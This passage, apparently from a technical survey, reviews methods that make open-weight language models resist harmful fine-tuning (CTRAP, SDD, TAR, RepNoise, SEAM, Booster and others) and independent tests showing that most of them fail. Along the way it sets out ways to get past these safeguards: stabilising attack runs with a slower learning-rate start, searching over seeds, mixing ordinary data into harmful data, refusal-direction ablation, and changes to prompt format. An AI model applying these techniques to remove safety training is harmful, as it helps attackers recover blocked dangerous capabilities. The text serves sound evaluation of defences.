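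It is low when the model predicts "error" at every position. CTRAP wants this only after an attack, so it simulates one harmful step and measures the collapse loss there:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{col}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla L_B(\theta)\big)$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ trains the released model on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 ordinary dialogues, and both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1. To first order, the second part equals

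$$L_{\text{col}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla L_B(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{col}}(\theta)$$

so training lines the harmful gradient up with the gradient of the collapse loss. A step towards harmful answers is then also a step towards "error". The first term would make the released model output "error" too, and the ordinary dialogues in $L_{\text{align}}$ have to prevent that.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models for customers, and they trained and attacked their models with LoRA. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, Gemma2-9B gave harmful answers to 43.8% of test prompts with ordinary safety training and 2.5% with CTRAP. With 500 examples, the rates were 65.5% and 11.3%. The rate with CTRAP rose as the attack grew, although a deepening collapse of the model should have kept it near zero.

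The main results report harmfulness after these attacks but not general ability, so they don't show how far the models had collapsed. The paper plots the collapse loss during harmful training and describes it as rising. By the definition above, the loss should fall as the model approaches "error", so these curves are hard to interpret.

The size of the simulated step matters a lot. In a test with 100 harmful examples, harmfulness was 2.2% with a step size of 0.1, but 8.4% with 0.05 and 10.8% with 0.5. CTRAP's safety training took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training.

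### Answering a different question

*SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmful prompt with a fluent answer to a different question. The answer to a question about how to kill a person, for example, might be instructions for making coffee. SDD then fine-tunes the model on these pairs with the standard loss, without simulating an attack.

The reasoning is that an attacker has to make the harmful answer more likely than the model's current answer. Training against a refusal removes only the refusal, but training against a good piece of writing on a harmless subject should also make the model worse at writing. The model no longer has to refuse, as long as it doesn't produce harmful answers.

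Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified model that selects features and combines them linearly. The theorem shows that harmful fine-tuning lowers general ability for some settings of the model, but not that SDD's training leads to such a setting. In practice, fine-tuning may not lower general ability, because it could make coffee instructions unlikely after a question about killing while leaving them just as likely after a question about coffee. Chen and colleagues report that SDD worked in their experiments, but in the longer attacks of *A Few Steps Further*, the SDD and CTRAP models both ended up more harmful than at release.

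### Accidental collapse

A model designed to fail when trained on a harmful task might also fail when a user trains it on a legitimate one. The risk is greatest when the legitimate dataset resembles the harmful one, because training on either then changes the parameters in similar ways. For example, a team training a model to recognise abusive messages has to use abusive messages as training data.

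Most of the published tests use data far from the blocked task. The SEAM model learned film reviews, news topics and school mathematics about as well as the original model, with differences of 0.4, −0.3 and −1.5 percentage points. It also stayed within 1.4 points of the original after fine-tuning on exam questions about mathematics and logic, medicine, or law and politics. Averaged over three language models, CTRAP changed accuracy by 0.7 points on film reviews, −0.7 on news and 0 on mathematics. The mathematics average includes a loss of 3.0 points for Qwen2-7B and a gain of 3.1 for Gemma2-9B.

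In a more demanding test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the SEAM model with LoRA on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with suitable answers. Its ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. The share of safe requests it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%, and it still refused 98% of unsafe ones. This is good evidence that alarming words alone don't set off the collapse, but weaker evidence about what happens when users' data contain text that is actually harmful.

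The test of the image method was much easier. The harmless pictures showed dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees, and after 100 steps the protected models still made normal pictures. But Gao and colleagues did not test pictures of clothed people, such as those in a fashion catalogue. Users who fine-tune on such pictures are most at risk, because the method deliberately links nudity to concepts such as "woman".

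### Training on harmful and ordinary data together

An attacker can try to protect the model's general ability by including ordinary examples in the harmful training. In the two-parameter example, adding the gradients gives $(0.2, 0.6)$, and a step of 0.1 along it moves the parameters by $(-0.02, -0.06)$. The losses then change by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -0.02, \qquad \Delta L_G \approx (-0.8)(-0.02) + 0.6(-0.06) = -0.02$$

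Both losses fall. The attacker makes a fifth of the progress per step but no longer damages the model. For two gradients of length 1, each loss falls by $0.1(1 + c)$, which is zero only when the gradients are exactly opposite.

Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of harmful and ordinary data, using the attack at a learning rate of 0.00005. With 20% harmful data, the largest share in these mixtures, harmfulness was 76.6 for the undefended model and 9.5 for the SEAM model. They describe the SEAM model's ability as declining gradually as the harmful share grows, but it was 50.8% with this mixture and 51.5% with no harmful data. The same attack with only harmful data had reduced it to 42.7%. The ordinary data therefore prevented the collapse, and the protection came from SEAM's resistance to learning harmful answers. That resistance weakened as the harmful share grew from 0 to 20%, with harmfulness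 rising from 4.0 to 9.5.

A related test kept the harmful dataset and added the loss on ordinary text with a weight of up to 0.2. Harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Three of the four harmfulness scores with the added loss are identical to those for the mixtures. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, so this result is weaker evidence.

CTRAP also did well when harmful data was mixed with ordinary data. When a quarter of the training data was harmful and the rest was film reviews, Gemma2-9B gave harmful answers to 3.3% of test prompts, compared with 28.4% after ordinary safety training. The attacker in this test added the reviews to hide the harmful examples from the company. An attacker with an open-weight model would instead choose ordinary data that preserves the model's general ability, and film reviews are too narrow for that.

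Addressing either objection makes the other harder to address. An honest user may accidentally include a few harmful examples in a large dataset, and the model should survive them, but an attacker can dilute harmful data to the same level. Self-destruction gives no protection at that level, so the developer has to rely on the kind of resistance that earlier methods aimed for.

Some attacks don't follow the harmful gradient. One published technique finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to remove it. It succeeded on 99% of harmful requests with the original Llama-2-7B and 98% with the SEAM version. Further training on 500 more varied refusals reduced this to 36%.

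## Testing whether the block survives further training

A model can resist every attack its developer simulated and still fail against one the developer didn't try, so the finished model needs its own test. Errors in that test tend to make the defence look stronger than it is, because even a weak defence can resist a badly run attack.

### The procedure

A credible test goes like this:

1. Before seeing any results, the testers decide what counts as a successful attack. They set a score on the blocked task, a minimum level of general ability, and limits on the attacker's steps, data and methods.
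2. They run every attack on the undefended model too. If an attack fails there, its failure on the defended model means nothing.
3. They search for the best learning rate and other settings separately for each model, since settings that suit the undefended model may not suit the defended one.
4. They repeat each attack with several random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples.
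5. They vary the attacker's data and training method. The data should include blocked examples from a new source and also harmless text. The methods should include full fine-tuning, LoRA and at least one widely used training program that the defence's developers did not write.
6. They extend the runs until the blocked skill stops improving. Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple check for attacks with deceptive inputs, which is that doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful.
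7. They measure the blocked skill and general ability at regular points during each run and plot the two together.

Recent test suites do much of the work of checking whether a block survives further training. *A Few Steps Further* tracks harmfulness and ability at 21 points for each defended model and its undefended counterpart, and *TamperBench* tries 40 settings for each combination of attack and model.

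The number to report is the best result the attacker could have kept. With $B$ for the score on the blocked task, $G$ for general ability and $\theta_{a,s,t}$ for the model after $t$ steps of attack $a$ with seed $s$, it is

$$B^* = \max_{a,\,s,\,t}\; B(\theta_{a,s,t}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\theta_{a,s,t}) \ge G_{\min}$$

A maximum over many noisy measurements also picks out lucky ones, so the testers should score the winning model again on fresh questions.

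A handful of seeds gives weaker evidence than it may seem to. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that $n$ failures leave plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If every fine-tuning run in a test fails to restore the blocked skill, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate per run is 63% after three runs, 45% after five and about 10% after thirty. An attacker whose runs each succeed 45% of the time needs a little over two attempts on average.

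### Repeating the published attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran many of these checks on two published defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, does not simulate attacks. It combines a retain loss, a negated loss on harmful answers, and a term that makes the model's internal representations of harmful answers look like random noise.

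The RepNoise researchers claimed that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported tests against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues tested the models the original researchers released. They attacked only by fine-tuning, which both papers said their defences should withstand, and mostly kept to cases the papers covered.

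The RepNoise code used the attack data in the same order every time, so repeating an attack could not change its result. Qi and colleagues kept the original program and settings but shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five RepNoise models scored almost the same as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

Seeds mattered as much for TAR. In the original results, two attacks left the model's WMDP biology score near the 25% expected from guessing, and another raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, the best result of each was above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of about 70%. The original figures all lay within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine but came from runs that happened to favour the defence.

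The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues repeated them with a standard training program from Hugging Face. The RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one, and the results for TAR varied less between runs. The original RepNoise program had trained the attacker's model to predict the prompts and the padding that fills out short examples as well as the answers, while the new one trained it only on the answers. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training program alone. But they had also switched from always choosing the most likely next word to sampling words at random when generating answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the program's effect.

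They also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test examples appeared in the data used to train and attack the model. They built a new test with 699 questions and up to 4,986 attack examples, with no overlap between the questions, the attack examples and the defence's training data. The defended and undefended models again did not differ significantly after the attack.

### When the attack run breaks down

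TAR made some attacks unreliable. Qi and colleagues found that in the failed runs, the first few gradients were extremely large and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients caused huge parameter changes that damaged the whole model. A damaged model scores badly on the biology questions whether or not it still has the knowledge.

An attacker can respond by starting with smaller steps. Qi and colleagues increased the learning rate more slowly at first and reduced it gradually later. The jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly to near zero, and the attack recovered most of the biology score much more consistently. It needed the same computation as the version that often failed, about $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations.

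Counting the failed runs as resistance would therefore have been a mistake. When a run diverges, people who train neural networks normally change the settings and try again. A tester who sees a sudden jump in the loss should do the same before crediting the defence. Instability is real protection only if it persists under the standard methods for stabilising training.

### A low score with the knowledge intact

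The usual WMDP test compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on it, which is no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama-3's chat format. The model then tended to answer in sentences, so they had people and GPT-4o identify the chosen option in each answer. Its accuracy was above 45%, even though they counted unclear answers as wrong.

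A smaller change, adding the standard marker for the start of a text, had a similar effect. It raised the defended model's score from 24.0% to 39.8%, while the undefended model's score rose only from 71.1% to 73.2%. The defended model's low score had therefore depended partly on the exact form of the question.

The corrected TAR model, trained on cleaner data, did not have this weakness, and its score stayed between 24% and 28% in all formats. But a consistently low score can have causes other than missing knowledge, so Qi and colleagues propose a stricter test. If a model has lost some knowledge, fine-tuning on data that do not contain it should not bring it back.

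Both defences failed this test. The RepNoise model largely returned to answering harmful questions after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, which took less than half the computation of the original attack with 10,000 harmful ones. Fine-tuning the corrected TAR model only on text it was meant to retain restored most of its biology score. The model may have relearned some biology from this text, because the researchers had filtered the collection for relevance to biology before setting the blocked passages aside. But in some runs, fine-tuning on biology passages also restored the model's chemistry and cybersecurity scores. Passages on cell biology could hardly have taught it cybersecurity, so that knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

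*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* had reported a more favourable result after training on harmless data. Two passes over economics texts raised the biology score only from 28.1% to 30.1%, while the economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. However, the learning rate was a tenth of Qi and colleagues', and the subject was further from biology than theirs. A single mild test on unrelated data therefore can't show that the knowledge is gone.

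### Scores that hide a broken model

Multiple-choice scores can also hide damage to a model's writing. The main measure of wanted skills for TAR was MMLU, which, like WMDP, only requires the model to choose a letter. Qi and colleagues tried a wider range of tests on the released models, before any attack:

| Test | Undefended (%) | First TAR model (%) | Corrected TAR model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
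| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (writing programs) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

These figures favour TAR, because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the marker for the start of a text and reported the better result. The corrected model lost 10.7 points on MMLU and nearly all its ability to solve mathematics problems in writing. Many of its answers were strings of unrelated words and symbols. It also complied with ordinary harmful requests more often than the undefended model did, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training.

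The damage was worst near the blocked subject. Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 elementary questions such as "What is microbiology?" and used the language model GPT-2 to measure the *perplexity* of the answers, which is higher when text is less predictable and less fluent. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. The cleaner data had fixed one weakness in TAR but made the model worse at harmless biology.

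Evaluations also have to measure general ability after the attack. The TAR paper acknowledges that when the model kept a low WMDP score after an attack, it also scored low on wanted subjects, while many rival methods kept their scores on wanted subjects in preliminary experiments. The researchers consider this acceptable because preserving the model's general ability is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if no attack within the attacker's budget can recover the blocked skill without ruining the model. But a single ruined model doesn't establish this, because the attacker can try again with gentler settings. The researchers also warn that honest users may end up with a poor model if their fine-tuning data happen to contain blocked material.

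### How the original researchers responded

The TAR researchers accepted several of the criticisms. They cleaned the wanted data, fixed the bug in the order of the attack data, and confirmed that results varied between seeds in 1,000-step attacks. In their current paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, not thousands, and say results at 500 steps are consistent across seeds for nearly all their attacks.

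The attacks by Qi and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, so they contradict the original claim more directly than the revised one. The revised tests do not include the slower start that made those attacks reliable, so it is not known whether the corrected model withstands 500 steps of such an attack. The revision also does not remove the weakness against LoRA, which Qi and colleagues had described as a security failure for any defence whose attackers might use LoRA.

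*Representation Noising* reports similar weaknesses in an appendix. A stronger attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.74 out of 1, but the researchers left it out of the main results because they wanted to show learning rates and amounts of data at which other methods had succeeded. They also describe their method as very sensitive to the random seed. With one seed, it withstood three passes of fine-tuning, but with another it failed after a single pass at the same learning rate. They give this sensitivity as their reason for not reporting an average over seeds, but readers needed to see results from several seeds because the results varied so much.

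### Average and worst case

Qi and colleagues also criticise the averaging of TAR's results across attacks. Only two of the 28 original attacks used LoRA, and those two largely removed the block. If the other 26 had left the model scoring 28% and the two LoRA attacks had raised it to 65% (invented numbers), the average would have been 30.6%, which is close to the score from guessing, even though an attacker who used LoRA would get 65%.

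Averages can even reverse the order of two defences. The following table is entirely invented. It gives percent correct on a blocked multiple-choice task after fine-tuning, where guessing would score 25%:

| Learning rate | Steps | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 52 | 26 | 36 |
| Low | 5,000 | 66 | 28 | 40 |
| Medium | 500 | 63 | 27 | 38 |
| Medium | 5,000 | 70 | 30 | 43 |
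| High | 500 | 69 | 29 | 41 |
| High | 5,000 | 70 | 68 | 45 |
| Average | | 65.0 | 34.7 | 40.5 |
| Worst case for the defender | | 70 | 68 | 45 |

Defence A has the better average and does better in five of the six comparisons. But an attacker who can run 5,000 steps will use the high learning rate and recover almost everything, whereas the best attack on defence B recovers only 45%. In a test limited to 500 steps, A would have looked better on both the average and the best attack.

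The average also depends on which attacks the testers include. If they added four more short attacks at low learning rates, and each left A at 26%, A's average would fall to 31.2%. Its worst case would not change, and A would be no harder to attack.

General ability could change how the table should be read again. If defence A's score of 29% after 500 steps at the high rate came from a model whose general ability had collapsed, the score would be evidence of a failed run. The testers would then need to find stable settings before they could say what A withstands at 500 steps.

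A similar reversal occurs in real data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compared RepNoise with BECON on a harmful-answer score where lower is better. In one attack, RepNoise scored 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 with three different seeds, while BECON scored 34.3, 33.1 and 32.9. RepNoise has a slightly better average (32.7 compared with 33.4), but its worst score is much higher. The paper's main results used only the first seed, which made RepNoise look far better, but BECON scored better with the other two.

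The average still helps estimate how much searching an attacker must do. If only one attack in six succeeds, finding it takes more work than if all six do. But the search may take only a few extra runs, and once someone publishes a successful setting, others can use it without searching.

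## How long the block has held in independent tests

Qi and colleagues re-tested only two defences. In 2026, *A Few Steps Further* tested six by training the attacked models for longer, and *TamperBench* searched for the best settings of nine attacks. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted the steps needed to restore blocked biology knowledge.

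### Fifteen defences and four objectives

*A Few Steps Further* sorts fifteen defences by their intended effect on an attacker. Twelve try to keep the harmful loss high, which the paper calls *anchoring*. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, are meant to make the model self-destruct.

The paper then sorts the same defences by training objective. Each objective starts from $L_{\text{align}}$, the loss for good behaviour at release, and prepares the model for some simplified picture of the attacker:

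| Objective | Defences | What the training covers |
|---|---|---|
| $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_G(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | Disturbances from a limited set $\Delta$ |
| $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_B(\theta) + \gamma R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA | The model's internal activations at the time of training |
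| $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA | A simulated attack of limited length |
| $L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD | A link between harmful progress and general damage |

In the first row, $\delta$ is a small disturbance to the network's parameters or activations. The goal of training is a model that still refuses under the worst disturbance in $\Delta$. Vaccine disturbs the activations, while VAA disturbs the parameters and gives extra weight to the safety examples on which the model is currently doing worse. In the second row, $R_{\text{purge}}$ stands for terms like RepNoise's, which remove useful structure from the activations on harmful text. The third row is the look-ahead family, where $\theta'$ is the parameters after a simulated attack. In the last row, $L_{\text{couple}}$ makes improvement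 on harmful text degrade the rest of the model.

Some of the placements are approximate. AntiDote appears in the first row in the paper's tables, but the text also describes it as a look-ahead defence because it trains against generated attacks. LoX strengthens the main directions in which ordinary safety training had already changed the weights, and involves no training of its own.

Every objective in the classification protects the model within some region or for some number of steps, and nothing keeps the parameters there after release. An attacker who trains for long enough should therefore leave the protected region. The region could still be too large to leave within a realistic training budget, so experiments have to settle whether every block fails in practice.

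### Three passes over the same harmful data

The researchers tested Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They classified MLAC, TAR and SEAM but did not test them. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single harmful step, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about the long simulated attacks that set MLAC and TAR apart.

The researchers applied each of six defences to four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then used LoRA to fine-tune every defended model, and the undefended originals, on 9,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails. Each run made three passes over the data, or 3,375 steps. They repeated the runs at peak learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, for a total of 72 runs on defended models.

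Harmfulness was measured as the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 requests that were not in the attack data. StrongREJECT uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request. General ability was measured as the average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four public tests.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, almost the same as the undefended model at 0.528.

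Many of the defences also did little even to delay the rise in harmfulness. In most defended runs, it happened during the first pass, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

An increase over release is a low bar, however, because a model can become slightly more harmful and still be well protected. The size of the increase matters, and so does what happens to general ability. The following runs all used the highest learning rate:

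| Model and defence | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release (%) | Ability at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 | 0.393 | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 | 0.521 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3, VAA | – | 0.241 | 45.5 | 25.5 |
| Zephyr, VAA | – | at most 0.069 | 42.5 | 37.8 |

The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, producing a more harmful and more capable model. CTRAP should have left a model that could only repeat the word "error". Instead, the attack on Zephyr lowered the model's ability by only 7.3 percentage points and made it very harmful, even though the attacker hadn't added ordinary text to protect its ability.

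With VAA on Qwen3, by contrast, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while ability dropped to about chance level on four-option questions. VAA is an anchoring defence and isn't designed to make the model self-destruct, so this collapse looks accidental, though it still hindered the attacker in this run.

Only VAA on Zephyr held, with harmfulness never rising above 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. But the defended model's ability at release, before any attack, was 42.5%, which is 23.9 points below the original Zephyr's 66.4%. The researchers also point out that the attacks were limited to three passes, so a longer attack might still succeed.

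Each run used a single random seed, so the three failed attacks on Zephyr with VAA, one at each learning rate, are weak evidence that this model is hard to attack.

All the runs used one dataset and one attack objective, and the researchers varied only how long the attacker trained. This makes the cause of the erosion easier to identify, but the results don't cover attackers who change their data or method. The choice of dataset favoured the defences, because the researchers had built them with examples from another part of BeaverTails that closely resembled the attacker's data.

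In other respects the defences may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers trained all the defended models themselves, using the original code where they could, and other settings might have worked better. They also adapted SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove biology knowledge, to harmful answers in general. The researchers used the same 600 questions to choose settings for four of the defences and to report the results, so the ability scores for those four are not an independent check.

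### Searching for the attacker's best settings

When an attack uses fixed settings, the tester's choice of learning rate can decide the result. *TamperBench* therefore searches for good attack settings separately for each model. Its main experiment covers 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences such as TAR.

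Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text, to test what honest users might do by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples in different forms, including one set translated into French. The last alters the model's internal inputs without changing its parameters.

An automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings for each fine-tuning attack on each model. It varied the learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, the maximum number of steps between 16 and 1,024, and several other settings. The researchers threw out every run in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and kept the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score. They did not search settings for the attack on internal inputs, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation.

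All 21 models scored above 0.74 (higher is worse) under at least one attack. TAR did best among the five defended models, with a worst score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL, which trains the model to represent harmful requests alike, reached 0.87.

TAR's advantage came with a large loss of general ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model didn't give a letter as instructed, which the automatic marking counted as wrong. When a language model marked the answers instead, the score rose only to 24%, so most of the loss was not due to the answer format.

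A weaker model also gives less useful answers to harmful requests, so it could get a lower harmfulness score even without a block. The researchers found that after an attack, small models gave vaguer answers than large ones, although they refused about as often. This doesn't fully explain TAR's score, because the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests, averaged over the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, the best attack got past most of the TAR model's refusals.

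The measured protection depends on the judge model. The main results used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a smaller model trained for judging, TAR's average score over the malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained seven defences from scratch on three models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. These 21 defended models are separate from the 21 in the main experiment. The results divide the defences roughly as follows:

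| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | Damage before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two | – |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | – |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 on the two Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 38–46% to 7–9% |

CTRL and T-Vaccine ended up at or below 10% on MMLU-Pro, the score expected from guessing, so any reduction in harmfulness there is worth little. CTRL's method may not be the cause of its low score, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data, without CTRL's rewriting, brought the score down to 3%.

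The third experiment is the most favourable to the defences. Because several of them, like Booster, were designed for weaker attackers, the researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and also searched for better defence settings. Without a defence, this attack raised the harmfulness of both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to 0.56. Booster with tuned settings lowered that to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. A simplified version of TAR, which simulates only one step, reduced harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

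When the researchers returned to the full-strength LoRA attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82. Better defence settings had helped the models withstand an attack with a limited budget, but they gave almost no protection against the larger one.

*TamperBench* mainly tests whether models keep refusing. It doesn't cover defences that try to remove knowledge, which it leaves to later work. A model could stop refusing and still lack the knowledge to answer well, so these results can't show how long blocked knowledge stays blocked.

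### How many steps it takes to relearn biology

Rosati and colleagues measured how long the block held by fine-tuning models on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and testing them on 255 others. A run ended when the model passed 60% accuracy, when its general language ability broke down, or after 510 steps. They repeated each run with three seeds.

The table gives the average number of steps to the end of a run at four learning rates. Where models were still below 60% after 510 steps, it gives their average accuracy at that point instead. ELM, RMU and GradDiff remove knowledge without simulating an attack.

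| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 46.8% | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 44.4% | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7% | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At a learning rate of 0.00001, the TAR model regained the knowledge after about 66 steps, compared with 23 for ELM and 20 for the undefended model. TAR roughly tripled the attacker's work, but at six questions per step, the attack still needed only about 400 training examples.

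At a learning rate of 0.000001, the TAR model's accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60% after 93. A tester who tried only this rate would conclude that the block holds, but training at the next rate in the table would restore the knowledge after 126 steps.

The slow attack may simply have been too short. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, changes each parameter by very roughly the learning rate at every step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run gives a crude measure of how far an attack can move the model. Rosati and colleagues raised the rate gradually over the first tenth of the run. If it then fell in a straight line to zero, as is usual with their type of schedule, the sums are

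$$\sum_{t=1}^{66} \alpha_t \approx 0.0004 \quad \text{(peak rate } 0.00001\text{)}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{510} \alpha_t \approx 0.00026 \quad \text{(peak rate } 0.000001\text{)}$$

On this measure, the slow attack ended about two thirds of the way to the point where the faster one succeeded. So the near-total resistance at the low rate and the quick recovery at the higher rate could both reflect the same delay.

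At the low rate, TAR still withstood several times as much training as the undefended model, which passed 60% when the sum had reached only about 0.00007. It also held up better than GradDiff, which had climbed to 44.4% by the end. TAR's advantage over GradDiff disappears at higher rates. GradDiff, which uses no simulated attacks, took about 70 steps at 0.00001, much the same as TAR, although its results varied more between seeds.

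The attack suited the test unusually well because both used questions from the same collection. Even the undefended model rose from 48.2% to over 60% within 20 steps, so some of the improvement must come from learning how to answer such questions or from new facts in them. The step counts therefore reflect more than the recovery of hidden knowledge.

The comparison with the undefended model is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper names the base model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one place and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in another. Rosati and colleagues also had an interest in the other defences failing, because they were introducing their own, SpecDef. To limit this problem, they tested publicly available models that other groups had already trained.

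TAR slowed the loss of refusals much less. In a separate test, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers until a classifier judged over 60% of the models' answers harmful. At a learning rate of 0.00001, this took about 76 steps for TAR and 63 for an undefended Llama model. RepNoise, which Rosati had helped develop, took 130. At 0.000001, the undefended model passed 60% after 293 steps. After 2,597 steps, the TAR model was at 58.1% and the RepNoise model was at 9.8%. The comparison is rough because the defended models don't all come from the same version of Llama.

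Image generators gave a similar result. Rosati and colleagues used LoRA to retrain a version of Stable Diffusion from which an earlier method had erased nudity. Without further protection, a detector then found nudity in 119 of 205 test images. With IMMA, it found nudity in 62, though the count varied widely between runs. In another test, IMMA did not stop Van Gogh's style from returning within ten passes over the training pictures.

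### Comparing the tests with the developers' claims

*TamperBench* cites a 2025 review of the field by Casper and colleagues. The review found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in tests by other researchers was several hundred steps.

Part of the gap arises because people measured different things. The TAR researchers now claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and they attacked the biology model with passages of text. Rosati's team attacked with exam questions and recovered the knowledge in 66 steps. Both results can be correct, but resistance to 500 steps on biology texts doesn't justify a claim about 500 steps of fine-tuning in general.

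Booster's developers made claims only about its use by companies that run the fine-tuning themselves, and its results under the weaker attack in *TamperBench* independently support that use. Its failure under the full attack contradicts the stronger claim, which others might make, that Booster makes an open-weight model safe to release.

None of these three studies fine-tuned a model protected with MLAC or SEAM. Evidence on how long those two blocks last under fine-tuning still comes mainly from their developers.

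There is also evidence that some blocked knowledge was never removed from the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that some models protected with TAR and SEAM could be made to give harmful answers without any fine-tuning.

The tests support the claim that these methods can delay an attacker, at least for some models and settings, but not that the block is permanent. A model defended with TAR needed about three times as many steps as an undefended one to relearn biology, and a tuned Booster withstood a short attack that used little harmful data. Where harmfulness stayed low throughout, as with VAA on Zephyr, the defence had already removed much of the model's general ability.

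At a learning rate of 0.00001, TAR delayed the attacker by about 46 steps. That could protect someone who runs a short, gentle fine-tuning job and doesn't want to remove the safeguard, but the delay is negligible for someone who downloads the model in order to remove it.

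## Why resistance fades and what theory allows

A developer decides how many attack steps to simulate, trains the model and publishes a fixed set of weights before any attack begins. The attacker then chooses the data, optimiser and length of training, and can return to the original weights after every failure.

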